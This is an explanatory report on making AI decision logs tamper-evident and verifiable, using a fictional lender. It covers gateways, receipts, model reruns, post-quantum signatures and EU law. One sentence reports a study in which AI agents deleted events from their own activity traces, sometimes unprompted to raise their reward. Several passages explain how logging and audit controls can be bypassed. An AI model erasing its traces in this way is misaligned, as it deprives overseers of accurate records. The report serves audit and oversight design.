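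Emirdag requires exactly one record for every material action and requires omissions to be detectable. Emirdag argues that a gap in the sequence numbers or an odd timestamp is evidence of suppression, even if an attacker controls the software that captures the records.

Suppose the intruder on the lender's machine discards a decision before it gets the number 6,700. The next decision takes that number, so there is no gap. Emirdag also allows the custodian to assign numbers on arrival, in which case a record that nobody submits never gets a number. The recorded times are hardly more useful. The missing decision leaves 17 seconds between two records instead of nine, which stands out only because applications in this example arrive more regularly than real ones would.

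Emirdag's custodian shortens the time available for omitting a record, because it takes each record within five minutes and can prove that it did. But it cannot detect that a record is missing if it never expected that record. The draft defines evidence as attesting "to what was recorded", which is more accurate than its claim about suppression.

### A gateway that records first

The lender can make it hard to bypass the recorder by allowing only one program, a gateway, to issue decisions. The gateway holds the credentials for the letter and payment systems, which neither the model nor the staff have. It writes each decision to the log and releases the letter only after the database confirms the entry. The employee can still get a score from a private copy of the model but cannot send an official refusal or pay out a loan.

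Shaw tested whether a service built this way keeps its records complete when parts of it fail. In 70 runs totaling 155,946 requests, Shaw crashed, froze, slowed or disconnected the service and the systems it depended on, or filled their storage. A separate program recorded what each client was told and compared that with the log. Every decision that reached a client was in the log exactly once. The program could also detect losses, since it found the seven decisions that vanished when the database confirmed records too early.

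The faults did, however, leave 287 decisions in the log for requests that never got an answer, and they delayed 4,548 decisions past the client's two-second limit. A recorded approval therefore does not prove that the action took place. The lender's gateway should write a second record when the letter or payment goes out.

If Shaw's service does not answer, an agent by default carries on and leaves a note that it acted without a decision. The operator can set it to stop instead. Shaw found no unrecorded approvals in 17,810 calls through the client software, but for agents that must obey the policy, this result applies only if the operator has set them to stop.

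These tests cover faults, but not an operator who bypasses the gateway. Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, measured how badly a bypass affects a simple count. A counter in the gateway numbered the actions of AI agents, and simulated faults then removed some of the records. The estimated range contained the true total in 94 per cent of trials when every action went through the gateway, but in only 0.2 per cent when 5 per cent of actions bypassed it.

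Actions can also go through a gateway without getting their own records. Theodoro gave an agent a tool that ran many operations from one script. The agent used it for 86 per cent of its 1,283 actions, and the gateway recorded each script as a single call. *Auditable Agents* (2026) makes a related distinction between whether an action appears in a log and whether its record has enough detail to reconstruct the action. If an employee submits a file of 500 applications, the lender's gateway should write 500 records.

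### Receipts for the people affected

A receipt kept by someone other than the lender can expose a missing record. Many "receipts" for AI agents are weaker than the name suggests because the operator's own software signs them. *Notarized Agents* (2026), which proposes that the receiver of an action attest to it instead, gives two examples. The agent platform signs the receipts in Agent Receipts, an open format, and a gateway under the operator's control signs them in a product from the company Attested Intelligence.

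*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2026) describes software that signs a receipt for every tool call with a key the language model cannot read. This prevents the model from inventing calls, a safeguard that would have been useful with Replit's agent. The operator can still forge receipts because they have the key.

The lender should issue two receipts. The applicant gets the first on submission, and it contains a signed hash of the application. The second comes with the decision and contains the log's identity, the record's header, the main figures the model used, and an inclusion proof. Because the lender withholds each decision until a heartbeat covers it, the proof is ready when the decision goes out. For record 6,204 the proof takes 288 bytes, so the whole receipt could fit in a QR code on the letter. The applicant could scan the code with an app from the regulator.

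With this system, the employee's secret refusal would arrive without a valid proof. If the lender silently dropped an application, the applicant would have the first receipt but never get the second. If the recorder wrote an income of 24,000 instead of 42,000, the applicant could object the same day. The false reason would go undetected, because the applicant cannot know what the model relied on. The intruder's fraud would also go undetected, because the accomplices would keep quiet.

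Browsers check certificates automatically, but applicants would have to scan a code themselves, and most never will. If a refusal had no legal effect without a valid proof, applicants would have a reason to scan the code, and the lender would have a reason to log every refusal.

### Comparing the log with outside records

Zhao recommends checking the log against an independent record in which every relevant action must appear. An event in that record with no matching log entry suggests an omission, and a log entry with no matching event suggests a fabrication.

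Zhao illustrates this with a fictional firm that says a person approves every external email its AI agent sends. The firm has the agent's own log, a server's log of approvals, and a mail gateway's log of deliveries. For one email, the three logs agree that a named person approved the recipient and attachment at 10:02:11 and that delivery followed four seconds later. For another, the agent logged that a user clicked "confirm" in a chat window, and the mail gateway logged the delivery, but the approval server has no entry. That single email refutes the firm's claim, as long as the server's log is complete. For a third email, the logs can't settle whether a person approved it, because the firm lost an hour of the approval log while moving its storage.

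The mail gateway in this example is independent of the agent but not of the firm, whose IT department exports the log. In a dispute with the firm itself, somebody else would have to supply the deliveries. The lender's regulator has several outside records to choose from:

| Outside record | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bank's list of payments | Loans paid without a recorded approval | Refusals, because no money moves |
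| Credit bureau's list of enquiries | Applications without a recorded decision | Decisions made without a credit check |
| Mailing company's list of letters | Letters without a record | Letters sent by hand |
| Model provider's list of calls | Uses of a rented model without a record | Decisions by a private copy of the model |

A mismatch needs an explanation but does not prove misconduct, since an applicant may, for example, withdraw after the credit check. Matching records also requires shared identifiers. Emirdag's format has a field for outside references such as payment numbers, but the field can be left empty, so the lender should make it compulsory for approvals. Msebenzi outlines a way to commit to details of a payment inside the signed record, but has not yet confirmed it for any payment system.

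### Estimating what every log missed

If the outside records are incomplete too, the regulator can estimate how many decisions are missing from all of them. Biologists estimate animal populations in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many appear in both catches. With two lists, the estimate is:

```
missing from both = (only in list A × only in list B) / in both lists
```

Suppose 9,800 decisions appear in both the lender's log and the credit bureau's list, 200 appear only in the log, and 98 appear only on the bureau's list. The estimated number of decisions missing from both is 200 × 98 / 9,800, or two.

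Theodoro applied this method to AI agents, comparing their activity logs with the final state of the systems they had changed. In a live test with real outages, the estimated range contained the true number of actions in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro excluded another 23 runs because of technical faults. Counting those as failures gives 269 of 300, too few to show that the method reached its 90 per cent target. The final state was essential, because comparing only the two kinds of activity log, which had both lost records in the same outages, gave a correct range in 10 of the 277 runs.

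The formula assumes that a decision missing from one list is no more likely than any other to be missing from the second. A lender that hides a decision would also skip the credit check, which would break this assumption. In one of Theodoro's simulations, the activity logs lost records a fifth more often for actions that the final state could not show. The range then contained the true number only 19 per cent of the time, but it was barely wider than before, so the regulator could not detect the error from the result. The regulator can use the method to measure accidental losses but should not rely on it to find deliberate ones.

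### Attested hardware

Some processors can run a program in a protected area called a trusted execution environment. The processor hashes the program's code and signs the hash with a key that the machine's owner cannot normally extract. Through this process, called remote attestation, an outsider can compare the hash with that of a published version of the recorder.

Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway in a protected area that attests to its code, though they have not built this into their system. A verifier would then rely on a measurement of the code instead of trusting the operator not to have disabled the recorder. They warn that someone might steal the attestation key, or that actions might bypass the protected area.

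The second problem matters more for the lender. Attestation shows that an approved gateway was running, but not that it was the only route to the model. To close off the employee's route, the lender must keep the credentials for issuing letters and payments only inside the protected area.

The lender could also keep its heartbeat key there and release it only to an approved recorder. If the lender then disconnected the recorder, it could not have a separate server sign empty heartbeats. A signed measurement that includes the escrow holder's latest random value would show which recorder was running in that interval.

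An attested recorder would also be harder for the intruder to alter, but it would still log any false data that other software gave it, such as an income of 24,000 or a false reason. Kamimura's framework leaves attestation optional, so a log can follow the framework without any evidence of which software wrote it.

### Running the model again

A regulator with the model and the stored application can rerun decision 6,204. If the logged version of the model gives the recorded score of 540, the record matches the model. If an accomplice's application scores 480 in the rerun but the log shows 720, somebody falsified the record.

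The regulator can also test the stated reason by changing one field at a time. If doubling the income still leads to a refusal but changing the postcode leads to an approval, "income too low" is a poor explanation of the model's refusal.

Exact comparison works well for a small scoring model but often fails for large language models. Computers round arithmetic results, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. *Vosti* (2026) explains that the order can depend on which other requests a server is handling. A tiny difference can change one token (a word or part of a word), and the rest of the text may then diverge. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) repeated 20 runs of a fixed model, and only 16 matched the original token for token. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites an earlier study in which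 reasoning models on different hardware and settings diverged within about 100 tokens on almost every problem.

If the lender switches to a publicly available language model that writes a 300-token explanation with each decision, the regulator will need a test that allows for rounding differences but still detects tampering.

*TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) compares the numbers inside the model instead of its words. Just before a model chooses a token, its last layer produces thousands of numbers called activations. The largest ones are the least sensitive to rounding, so TOPLOC saves the 128 largest once every 32 tokens and compresses them into 258 bytes. The lender's explanation needs less than 3 kilobytes in total. The verifier passes the whole text through the same model at once, which is much faster than writing it again, and compares the resulting activations with the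 saved ones.

Each activation has an exponent, which gives its approximate size, and a mantissa, which gives its finer digits. A text fails if more than 38 of the 128 exponents differ, or if the mantissas of the activations with matching exponents differ too much on average. Unaltered runs on different processors and software produced at most 28 differing exponents. Secretly adding a short instruction to praise tacos produced at least 67, and using a different model produced at least 125. Ong and colleagues found no false alarms and no missed changes in their tests, though they expect smaller changes to the prompt or model to be harder to detect.

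TOPLOC has a serious weakness for this purpose because the saved activations show only that the model processed the text, not that the model wrote it (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025, *DiFR*). The lender could write "income too low" by hand, pass the sentence through the model, and save activations that match perfectly.

Their alternative, Token-DiFR, also checks how the model chose each token. A language model gives every possible next token a score, and the software adds random numbers so that the answers vary. These random numbers come from a starting value called a seed. If the log contains the seed, the verifier can generate the same ones:

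```
adjusted score = model's score + temperature × random number
gap            = highest adjusted score − adjusted score of the logged token
```

The gap between the logged token and the verifier's first choice is zero when the two match. In honest runs, more than 98 per cent of tokens matched, and rounding usually caused only small gaps in the rest. An explanation written by a person would produce many large gaps.

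Karvonen and colleagues mostly tested for technical changes, with the false alarm rate limited to 1 per cent. Token-DiFR detected a heavily compressed version of a model almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Detecting compression of only the model's working memory took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens. The method could not reliably detect a slight rise in one model's sampling temperature when the honest runs came from different types of processor.

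These results are averages over many tokens, which could hide a small edit. If the lender changed one word in an explanation, the method would evaluate the later tokens given the changed text, and most would match again. For a disputed record, the regulator should look at the largest gap as well as the average. The lender should not choose the seed, because it could try different seeds until the model wrote something convenient. Deriving the seed from the escrow holder's random value and the application's hash would prevent this.

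Both methods also require the regulator to have a copy of the model, so it cannot use them if the lender rents a model whose provider keeps it secret. *Seal, Then Sample* offers a cryptographic proof that anyone can check without the model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, checking a proof took 46 seconds, but running the model and preparing the proof took almost 14 hours. The proof covered only five of the 163 parts of the calculation. If one part were wrong and the five were chosen at random, the chance of catching the error would be about 3 per cent.

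Another approach is to remove the rounding differences. *Vosti* aims to make an entire language model server deterministic, so that the same request always gives the same answer. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* does this for the main calculations across different types of processor. If such systems become common, the regulator could return to exact comparison.

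Even if the model wrote the explanation, it may not describe what drove the decision. Emirdag's format can hold a hash of the model's reasoning, but the hash shows only that the text is unchanged. Agents' accounts can also be incomplete. Theodoro cites a study in which AI agents deleted events from their activity traces, and sometimes did so unprompted when it raised their reward. Changing an input, such as the postcode, and running the model again is a better test of what drove the decision than reading the explanation.

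### How many decisions to check

The regulator does not have to run every decision again. If a fraction *f* of the records is false and the regulator checks *m* at random, the chance of finding at least one false record is:

```
chance = 1 − (1 − f)^m
```

For a 95 per cent chance, the lender's 10,000 daily records require:

| False records in the day | *f* | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10% | 29 |
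| 100 | 1% | 299 |
| 10 | 0.1% | about 3,000 |

The formula assumes that the regulator recognises every false record it checks. If there is only one false record, the chance of finding it equals the share of the log that the regulator checks, so a 95 per cent chance would take 9,500 checks in a log of 10,000 records.

Heartbeats make sampling more effective, because a lender that cannot predict who will complain has to falsify many records in advance. If the lender refuses 40 per cent of applicants and records a false reason each time, checking six records at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one false record.

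The lender must not be able to predict the regulator's sample, so the regulator should draw it after the heartbeat arrives. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) similarly used TOPLOC to check text from untrusted computers, whose operators did not know which outputs the project would verify, so cheating on any output was risky.

If each check wrongly flags 1 per cent of honest records, a sample of 299 would produce about three false alarms, as many as the false records it would catch at *f* = 1%. Even an honest lender would have a 95 per cent chance of at least one false alarm. The regulator should repeat the check on every flagged record, using the same type of processor and software as the lender, because Karvonen and colleagues found that this makes small deviations easier to distinguish from rounding.

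The explanations in 299 records contain about 90,000 tokens. Karvonen and colleagues put the price of generating text at a few dollars per million tokens, so generating that much text would cost less than a dollar.

The formula also applies to applicants' receipts. If 2 per cent of applicants scan the code on their letters, a lender that keeps 149 refusals out of its log has a 95 per cent chance of being caught. If it hides only one, the chance is 2 per cent. Random checks therefore work against a lender that cheats routinely but do little to protect any one applicant. Anyone who disputes a decision should have the right to have it run again.

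## Keeping the evidence valid and private for years

Suppose the lender must be able to prove for seven years that its record of decision 6,204 has not been altered. In that time it will replace its signing key at least six times, a thief may copy one of the keys, and someone may break a cryptographic algorithm that is secure today. The lender must also keep the applicant's finances secret for those seven years, then erase them without damaging the rest of the log.

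### When a thief has the signing key

Suppose an intruder copies the lender's signing key on 3 June and the lender finds out on 20 June. The intruder can then sign backdated heartbeats.

Gondrom, Brandner and Pordesch (2007), in *Evidence Record Syntax (ERS)*, an internet standard for preserving evidence, give the general remedy: prove that the signed data already existed before the signature became unreliable. Heartbeat 90 reached its holder months before 3 June, so the intruder cannot have made it. A verifier can sort the lender's signatures by the first outside evidence of each:

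| First outside evidence of the signature | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Before 3 June | The intruder did not make it |
| From 3 to 20 June | The lender or the intruder could have made it |
| After 20 June, whatever date it bears | Reject it |

The date of a theft is often an estimate, so the cut-off should be the last day for which the lender can show that the key was safe.

The 2,448 heartbeats from those 17 days are probably genuine too. If the intruder had deposited a false one, the holder would have rejected the lender's own heartbeat with the same number, and the lender would have noticed within ten minutes. Stolen keys are more dangerous when a thief shows a forged checkpoint to someone who does not check it with the holders.

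A dishonest lender might falsely report a theft to disown heartbeat 90. Under the escrow contract, a theft report should therefore not cancel heartbeats the holder has already acknowledged. The lender receives every acknowledgement, so it can object at once to a heartbeat it did not send.

Checking software must also apply the cut-off date. If it rejected every signature from a revoked key, one theft could invalidate a year of genuine evidence. The register of logs should list when each key came into use, when the lender retired it and, after a theft, when it was last safe. It must also keep the old public keys for as long as anyone may need to check a signature. The lender should destroy each old private key as soon as a new one replaces it. Forward-secure schemes do this automatically.

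As with a witness's key, the lender should sign a routine key change with both the old key and the new one. After a theft, the old key's signature can't prove that the new key is genuine, because the thief could also use the old key to approve a new one. The lender should therefore register the hash of a spare public key at the start and keep the matching private key offline.

### Broken signatures and broken hashes

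If the lender, the witnesses, the holders and the timestamping authority all use the same signature algorithm, breaking it affects all their keys. According to transparency.dev's *TrustFabric and Post-Quantum*, a forger could then sign a false checkpoint in an honest log's name that readers could not distinguish from a real one. The forger could also add any witness's cosignature. So a dishonest lender could fake support for a rewritten log, and an opponent could frame an honest lender for a split view.

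The old evidence would keep much of its value because the hashes would still work. But proving who sent each heartbeat, and when, would then depend on the holders' records and testimony. A hash printed in a newspaper, as Surety's is, could still be dated without a signature.

A broken hash function can be worse, depending on the attack. In a collision attack, the lender would create two different versions of a record with the same hash before the heartbeat, then decide months later which one to show. The lender could have done this with record 6,204 only if it could already make collisions on the day of the decision.

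In a second-preimage attack, someone finds a different record with the same hash as an existing one. Years later, the lender could use this attack to replace record 6,204, and every heartbeat, cosignature, timestamp and newspaper would still match. Only a copy of the original record would expose the change. Such attacks are much harder than finding collisions. Researchers published collisions for MD5, an old hash function, in 2004, but it still has no practical second-preimage attack. transparency.dev estimates that quantum computers would reduce the security of a 256-bit hash such as SHA-256 to the equivalent of 128 bits, which would still make an attack infeasible.

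### Renewing timestamps before they fail

The method of Gondrom and colleagues, published as RFC 4998, is to get a new timestamp on the old one while the old one is still reliable. Suppose an authority timestamps a heartbeat in 2026 with a P-256 signature, and in 2028 the lender has that token timestamped again with a stronger algorithm. By 2033 P-256 is broken. The verifier then reasons backwards:

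1. The newer token is valid, so the older token existed in 2028.
2. Nobody could forge P-256 signatures in 2028, so the older token is genuine.
3. The heartbeat therefore existed in 2026.

If the lender waited until after P-256 had failed, the second step would be invalid, because someone could have forged the older token the day before.

The lender buys one timestamp a day, or about 2,550 in seven years. It can renew them all for about 8 cents, at Disig's current price, by putting the tokens into one Merkle tree and having only the root timestamped. The tree should also contain the holders' acknowledgements and the witnesses' cosignatures, which rely on signatures too, and the keys and revocation notices needed to check them.

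If the hash function is weakening, the lender must read all the archived data again, hash it with a new function and have the result timestamped, which the standard calls hash-tree renewal. Seven years of decisions make 25.6 million records, or about 26 gigabytes at 1,000 bytes each, which a computer can hash in minutes. Nobody has to trust the lender to do this honestly, because in a dispute the verifier checks the record against both the old hash and the new one, and an altered record would fail against the old root.

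The lender can prepare by adding a second 32-byte Merkle root to each heartbeat, computed with SHA3-256, which has a different design from SHA-256. The second tree must cover the full payloads, because the headers contain only their SHA-256 hashes. For renewal, the lender can use existing software such as Bouncy Castle, whose *Class ERSEvidenceRecord* has functions for both methods.

Renewing the evidence in time requires knowing that an algorithm is in danger. Gondrom and colleagues expect the archive or the data's owner to follow news of weaknesses, which is difficult if those who find one keep the details secret.

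### The announcement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI reported in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that their researchers, while testing unreleased AI models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the US government, but they named no algorithms and withheld their methods. They said there was no immediate threat to the public and that the findings did not affect the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute. Post-quantum algorithms run on ordinary computers but should also resist attacks by quantum computers. Both companies will move their own systems to these standards in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned.

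Two days earlier, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had confirmed that the discovery was new, valid and relevant to algorithms in use. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, would not say whether an attack needed a quantum computer, but he did not expect criminals to be able to exploit the discovery (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). As of 6 December, neither the companies nor the US government had said whether the affected standards were weakened or completely broken (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*).

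The lender therefore cannot tell whether P-256 or Ed25519, two widely used elliptic-curve signature methods, is affected. SHA-256 is probably safer. SLH-DSA, one of NIST's post-quantum standards, is built entirely from hash functions and can use SHA-256. If the companies are right that this standard is unaffected, SHA-256 presumably still resists the second-preimage attacks that would endanger old records.

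Much of the public confusion came from separate results that Anthropic published at the end of November. They concern lattices, the mathematics behind ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard. They include a quantum attack for which the work required grows more slowly with the size of the problem than experts had expected. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), written by a group of cryptographers, estimates that breaking the smallest version of ML-DSA this way would take far more than 2<sup>1000</sup> quantum operations. NIST (2026) remains confident in its standards.

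Newer algorithms can still fail. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme, though no production system was affected. CIRG therefore recommends combining algorithms based on different mathematics and designing systems so that any one algorithm is easy to replace.

### What an operator can do now

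An operator that signs with P-256 or Ed25519 does not need to start again. It should first protect its existing evidence by putting it all into one hash tree and having the root timestamped with a post-quantum signature. If its timestamping authority doesn't offer post-quantum signatures yet, the operator can deposit the root with both escrow holders and publish it in a newspaper.

Next, it should sign each new heartbeat with both its existing key and an ML-DSA key. OpenSSF's *Post Quantum Cryptography in Sigstore* (2026) describes the same arrangement for Rekor's checkpoints. Readers must require both signatures, because if they accepted either one, a forger would need to break only the weaker algorithm.

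ML-DSA signatures are large. The smallest version, ML-DSA-44, produces 2,420 bytes where Ed25519 produces 64, and its public key takes 1,312 bytes instead of 32. For the lender, the extra storage depends on what it signs:

| Algorithm | Bytes per signature | Seven years of heartbeats | Seven years of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| P-256 or Ed25519 | 64 | 24 MB | 1.6 GB |
| ML-DSA-44 | 2,420 | 890 MB | 62 GB |
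| ML-DSA-87 | 4,627 | 1.7 GB | 118 GB |

The lender could store 62 gigabytes, but would gain little from it. A record's own signature matters most in the ten minutes before a heartbeat covers it, and a 64-byte signature is enough for that unless someone can already forge one. Afterwards, the ML-DSA signature on the heartbeat protects every record under its root. An operator that makes 1,000 decisions a second would add 209 gigabytes a day by signing each record with ML-DSA-44, while its heartbeats would take up no more space than the lender's.

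Large signatures are also hard to fit on printed letters. The biggest QR code holds 2,953 bytes, and one ML-DSA-44 signature would take up most of that on an applicant's letter. The lender can instead print just the hashes and let the regulator's app fetch the signed heartbeat from an escrow holder. Merkle Tree Certificates will do much the same for websites, according to transparency.dev. One signature covers a batch of certificates, browsers get the signed checkpoints in advance, and a website sends only an inclusion proof.

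The witnesses also have to change their signature scheme. The specification *tlog cosignature* recommends ML-DSA-44 for new deployments, and Google's staging witnesses already use it. CIRG advises using the highest security level an application can support. The lender can follow this advice by signing its own heartbeats with ML-DSA-87, but the cosignature specification offers no ML-DSA version above ML-DSA-44.

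Adding a signature now takes less than a gigabyte of storage, so the lender has little reason to wait, even though NIST's timetable would allow a slower change. According to *NIST IR 8547 Final* (Ivezic, 2026), NIST's October 2026 report deprecates RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography after 2030. *NIST to Disallow Quantum-Vulnerable Cryptography After 2035* (EconoTimes, 2026) adds that NIST will disallow such algorithms after 2035 and that US federal agencies should change their digital signatures by 2031. A record written in December 2026, however, has to remain provable until December 2033.

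### Why a plain hash can reveal a name

Record 6,204 contains a hash of the applicant's name, so the lender can show the record to others without showing the name. A reader cannot reverse the hash but can guess the name by hashing a list of 50 million names, which takes an ordinary computer minutes, and looking for a match. Incomes are even easier to guess, because there are only 200,001 whole numbers from 0 to 200,000. The same method works on the content hash in a record's header if someone can guess the rest of the payload.

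A salt prevents this. It is a random value that the recorder adds before hashing:

```
commitment = H(salt, value)
```

A salt of 32 random bytes has 2<sup>256</sup> possible values for every name, so guessing is infeasible. To prove the name later, the lender reveals the name and the salt. Anyone can then recompute the hash, so the lender still cannot substitute another name.

Each value needs its own salt. If two records shared a salt, the same name would give the same hash in both, and readers could follow a person from one application to the next. Revealing a shared salt would also let readers test guesses about every other value that used it. The recorder must add salts from the beginning, because adding one to an old record would change its hash, which would then no longer match the heartbeats. For old records without salts, the lender can only limit who sees the hashes.

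### Erasing a payload while the chain still verifies

The chain hash uses the payload's hash, not the payload, so the lender can erase an applicant's data and leave the header in place. Gondrom and colleagues note that deleting one item from a hash tree does not affect the proofs for the others. But the lender may be unable to delete anything from backups or locked storage.

Encryption solves most of this. The recorder encrypts each record's payload, application and raw model output with a random key used only for that record. Destroying the key makes every copy unreadable. Sparysh and Verteletskyi treat key destruction as routine. PALA-1 has a record type for logging it, and a device may never drop these records.

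The content hash survives the erasure, so the payload must include a salt encrypted with the same key. Without the salt, someone could guess the erased data and check the guess against the hash. Hashing the encrypted bytes instead, as PALA-1 does, also prevents guessing. But with some common encryption methods, including AES-GCM, a dishonest lender could construct one ciphertext that decrypts to different contents under two keys, then choose which key to hand over. Hashing the salted payload before encrypting it prevents that.

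If the lender encrypts each daily deposit as a whole with the regulator's public key, the regulator can still read a payload after the lender has erased it. The lender should instead deposit the encrypted payloads in one file and the record keys in another, with each key encrypted separately for the regulator. The holder can lock the first file but must be able to delete single keys from the second. The encryption for the regulator should also be post-quantum, because someone who copied the files today could keep them until a quantum attack became possible.

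An operator could use erasure to destroy evidence. The holder should delete a key only after a date set when the lender wrote the record, or with the regulator's consent, and never during a complaint. The lender should log each deletion so that the next heartbeat shows when it happened.

### Whether destroying a key counts as erasure in the EU

Article 17 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their personal data erased. It makes exceptions for data that the law requires an organisation to keep and for data needed in legal claims. The lender can therefore refuse to erase record 6,204 only while one of these exceptions applies.

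Regulators have not fully accepted destroying a key as erasure. In its 2018 guidance on blockchains, where deletion is usually impossible, the French data protection authority, CNIL, wrote that making data inaccessible in this way comes close to the effect of erasure but, strictly speaking, is not erasure, because the encrypted data still exists. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, published draft guidelines on blockchains in April 2025. In them, the Board generally treats encrypted and hashed personal data as still personal data, and does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the law. Sparysh and Verteletskyi do not claim that their format satisfies any legal obligation.

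The lender has an easier task than the users of a public blockchain, because it can delete most copies. It should delete the encrypted payload wherever it can, destroy the key everywhere, including in backups, and remove any index that links the applicant to the record number. Only a salted hash and a header then remain, and nobody should be able to connect them to a person. This probably satisfies Article 17, but the lender should ask its data protection authority before relying on it.

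Encrypted copies that cannot be deleted carry some risk, because the cipher may weaken while they are still stored. In July 2026, Anthropic's researchers found a new attack on a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. The full version remains safe to use, but researchers may find several more such attacks during the lifetime of a locked backup.

### Disclosing a few records

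The same keys let the lender disclose record 6,204 without the other 25 million. The lender hands over the encrypted payload and that record's key, and the recipient decrypts the payload and compares its hash with the header. The keys must be independent random values, because if the lender derived them all from one master key, it could recompute a destroyed key at any time. Seven years of 32-byte keys take about 820 megabytes.

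The lender can disclose only part of a record if it hashes each field with its own salt and makes the payload a list of those hashes. The content hash then covers the list. For decision 6,204, the lender could give an outside expert the income, score and outcome, with their salts, and leave the address as a hash. The expert can confirm that the disclosed fields are original but learns nothing about the others.

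After seeing the list of field names, the regulator or court should choose which fields the lender discloses. If the lender decided alone, it could reveal a low income and withhold the postcode that caused the refusal.

### What the heartbeats reveal about the business

Anyone who sees the record counts in the heartbeats can track the lender's business volume every ten minutes. If the count normally rises by 69 per interval and begins to rise by 90 after an advertising campaign, competitors can infer that the campaign worked. A lasting slowdown could warn investors before the lender publishes its results. Intruders can tell from missed heartbeats when the lender's systems are having trouble. At night, an interval may contain only one decision, so someone who knows that a neighbour applied could tell when the lender decided. Extra deposits made after important events also reveal that such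 an event has just happened.

The lender could add dummy records so that every interval has 100. That would mean 14,400 records a day, 44 per cent more than now, and an unusually busy interval would still stand out. The lender would also have to keep the dummies' keys as long as the keys for real records, or it could erase a real decision and claim it was a dummy.

A better solution is to give the public witnesses a log of heartbeats instead of the decision log. Each entry is a salted hash of one heartbeat, so the log grows by one entry every ten minutes, however many decisions the lender makes. The witnesses' signatures still prevent the lender from showing different heartbeats to different readers. But the witnesses can no longer check that the decision log only grows, so the escrow holders must check this using the consistency proof attached to each heartbeat. The holders and the regulator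 see the true counts and should be bound by contract or law to keep them confidential.

Applicants' receipts can still reveal record numbers. A competitor who applies for a loan on two successive Mondays can subtract one number from the other and learn that the lender made about 70,000 decisions in between. The lender cannot easily hide these numbers, because an inclusion proof depends on the record's position in the log. A weekly total reveals less than a count every ten minutes, and most lenders could probably accept revealing it so that applicants can check the decisions about them.

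## Presenting the log to a regulator or court

A regulator will want to know whether the lender kept the records the law requires. A court will decide whether it can consider record 6,204 and, if so, how much to rely on it. None of the laws discussed here requires witnesses or heartbeats, but such outside evidence can still determine whether a regulator or court believes the log.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

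The Act's logging duties apply to "high-risk" AI systems. Annex III lists uses that count as high-risk, including hiring, law enforcement and the assessment of people's creditworthiness. Annex I covers AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. The lender's system falls under Annex III, and these articles apply to it:

| Article | Who must comply | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
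| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months |
| 26(6) | Deployer | Do the same with the logs under its own control |

The provider develops the system, or has it developed, and puts it into service under its own name. The deployer uses the system. A lender that uses a scoring model it built itself is both provider and deployer.

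Other EU or national laws can change the six-month minimum. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page and the copy of Article 19 on artificialintelligenceact.eu, financial institutions subject to EU rules on internal governance must keep the logs with the documents that financial services law already requires. The lender should therefore look up its retention period in financial services law. Six months would be too short anyway, because the record might no longer exist if an applicant complained in the seventh month.

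The European Commission's *Article 12* page defines the events to log by their purpose. The log must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, support the provider's monitoring after the system goes on sale, and let deployers monitor its operation. The article lists specific contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance. Those logs must show when each use began and ended, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and who verified the result. The Act therefore leaves most of the contents of record 6,204, a credit decision, to the lender.

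### Whether Article 12 requires tamper evidence

Article 12 does not mention tampering, hashes, signatures or methods of storage. Bindschaedler and colleagues write that it does not prescribe blockchains or cryptographic tamper evidence. Kamimura wrongly lists tamper-evident storage among the article's requirements. The list also includes a six-month minimum for keeping logs, which comes from Articles 19 and 26, and the names of the people involved, which Article 12 requires only for biometric systems.

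*Article 12 and the difference between a log and evidence* argues that the Act really requires records that a stranger can verify. Such records would be strong evidence, but Article 12 does not require them. Article 15, on cybersecurity, requires protection against unauthorised third parties. This may help against an intruder but not against the lender, which is not an unauthorised third party on its own machines.

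The lender could therefore comply with Article 12 using an ordinary database table. The Commission must still issue guidelines on applying the article. These could recommend tamper evidence, but they cannot create a new legal duty.

Under Article 99 of the EU AI Act, a company that gives an authority incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to a request, such as an altered log, can face a fine of up to €7.5 million or 1 per cent of its worldwide turnover. Heartbeats give the authority a way to detect the alteration.

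They can also show when an operator learned of a problem. Brömme notes that after becoming aware of a serious incident, providers of high-risk systems generally have 15 days to report it. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, requires an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. If an alert entered the lender's log on Monday and a heartbeat covered it ten minutes later, the lender could not credibly claim that the alert first appeared on Thursday.

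### When the duties begin

Many web pages, including artificialintelligenceact.eu, still give 2 August 2026 as the starting date, as does Kamimura's draft. That was the original date, but the EU changed it in July 2026, the month the draft came out.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems, such as the lender's, and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026. The amendment did not change the wording of Articles 12, 19 or 26.

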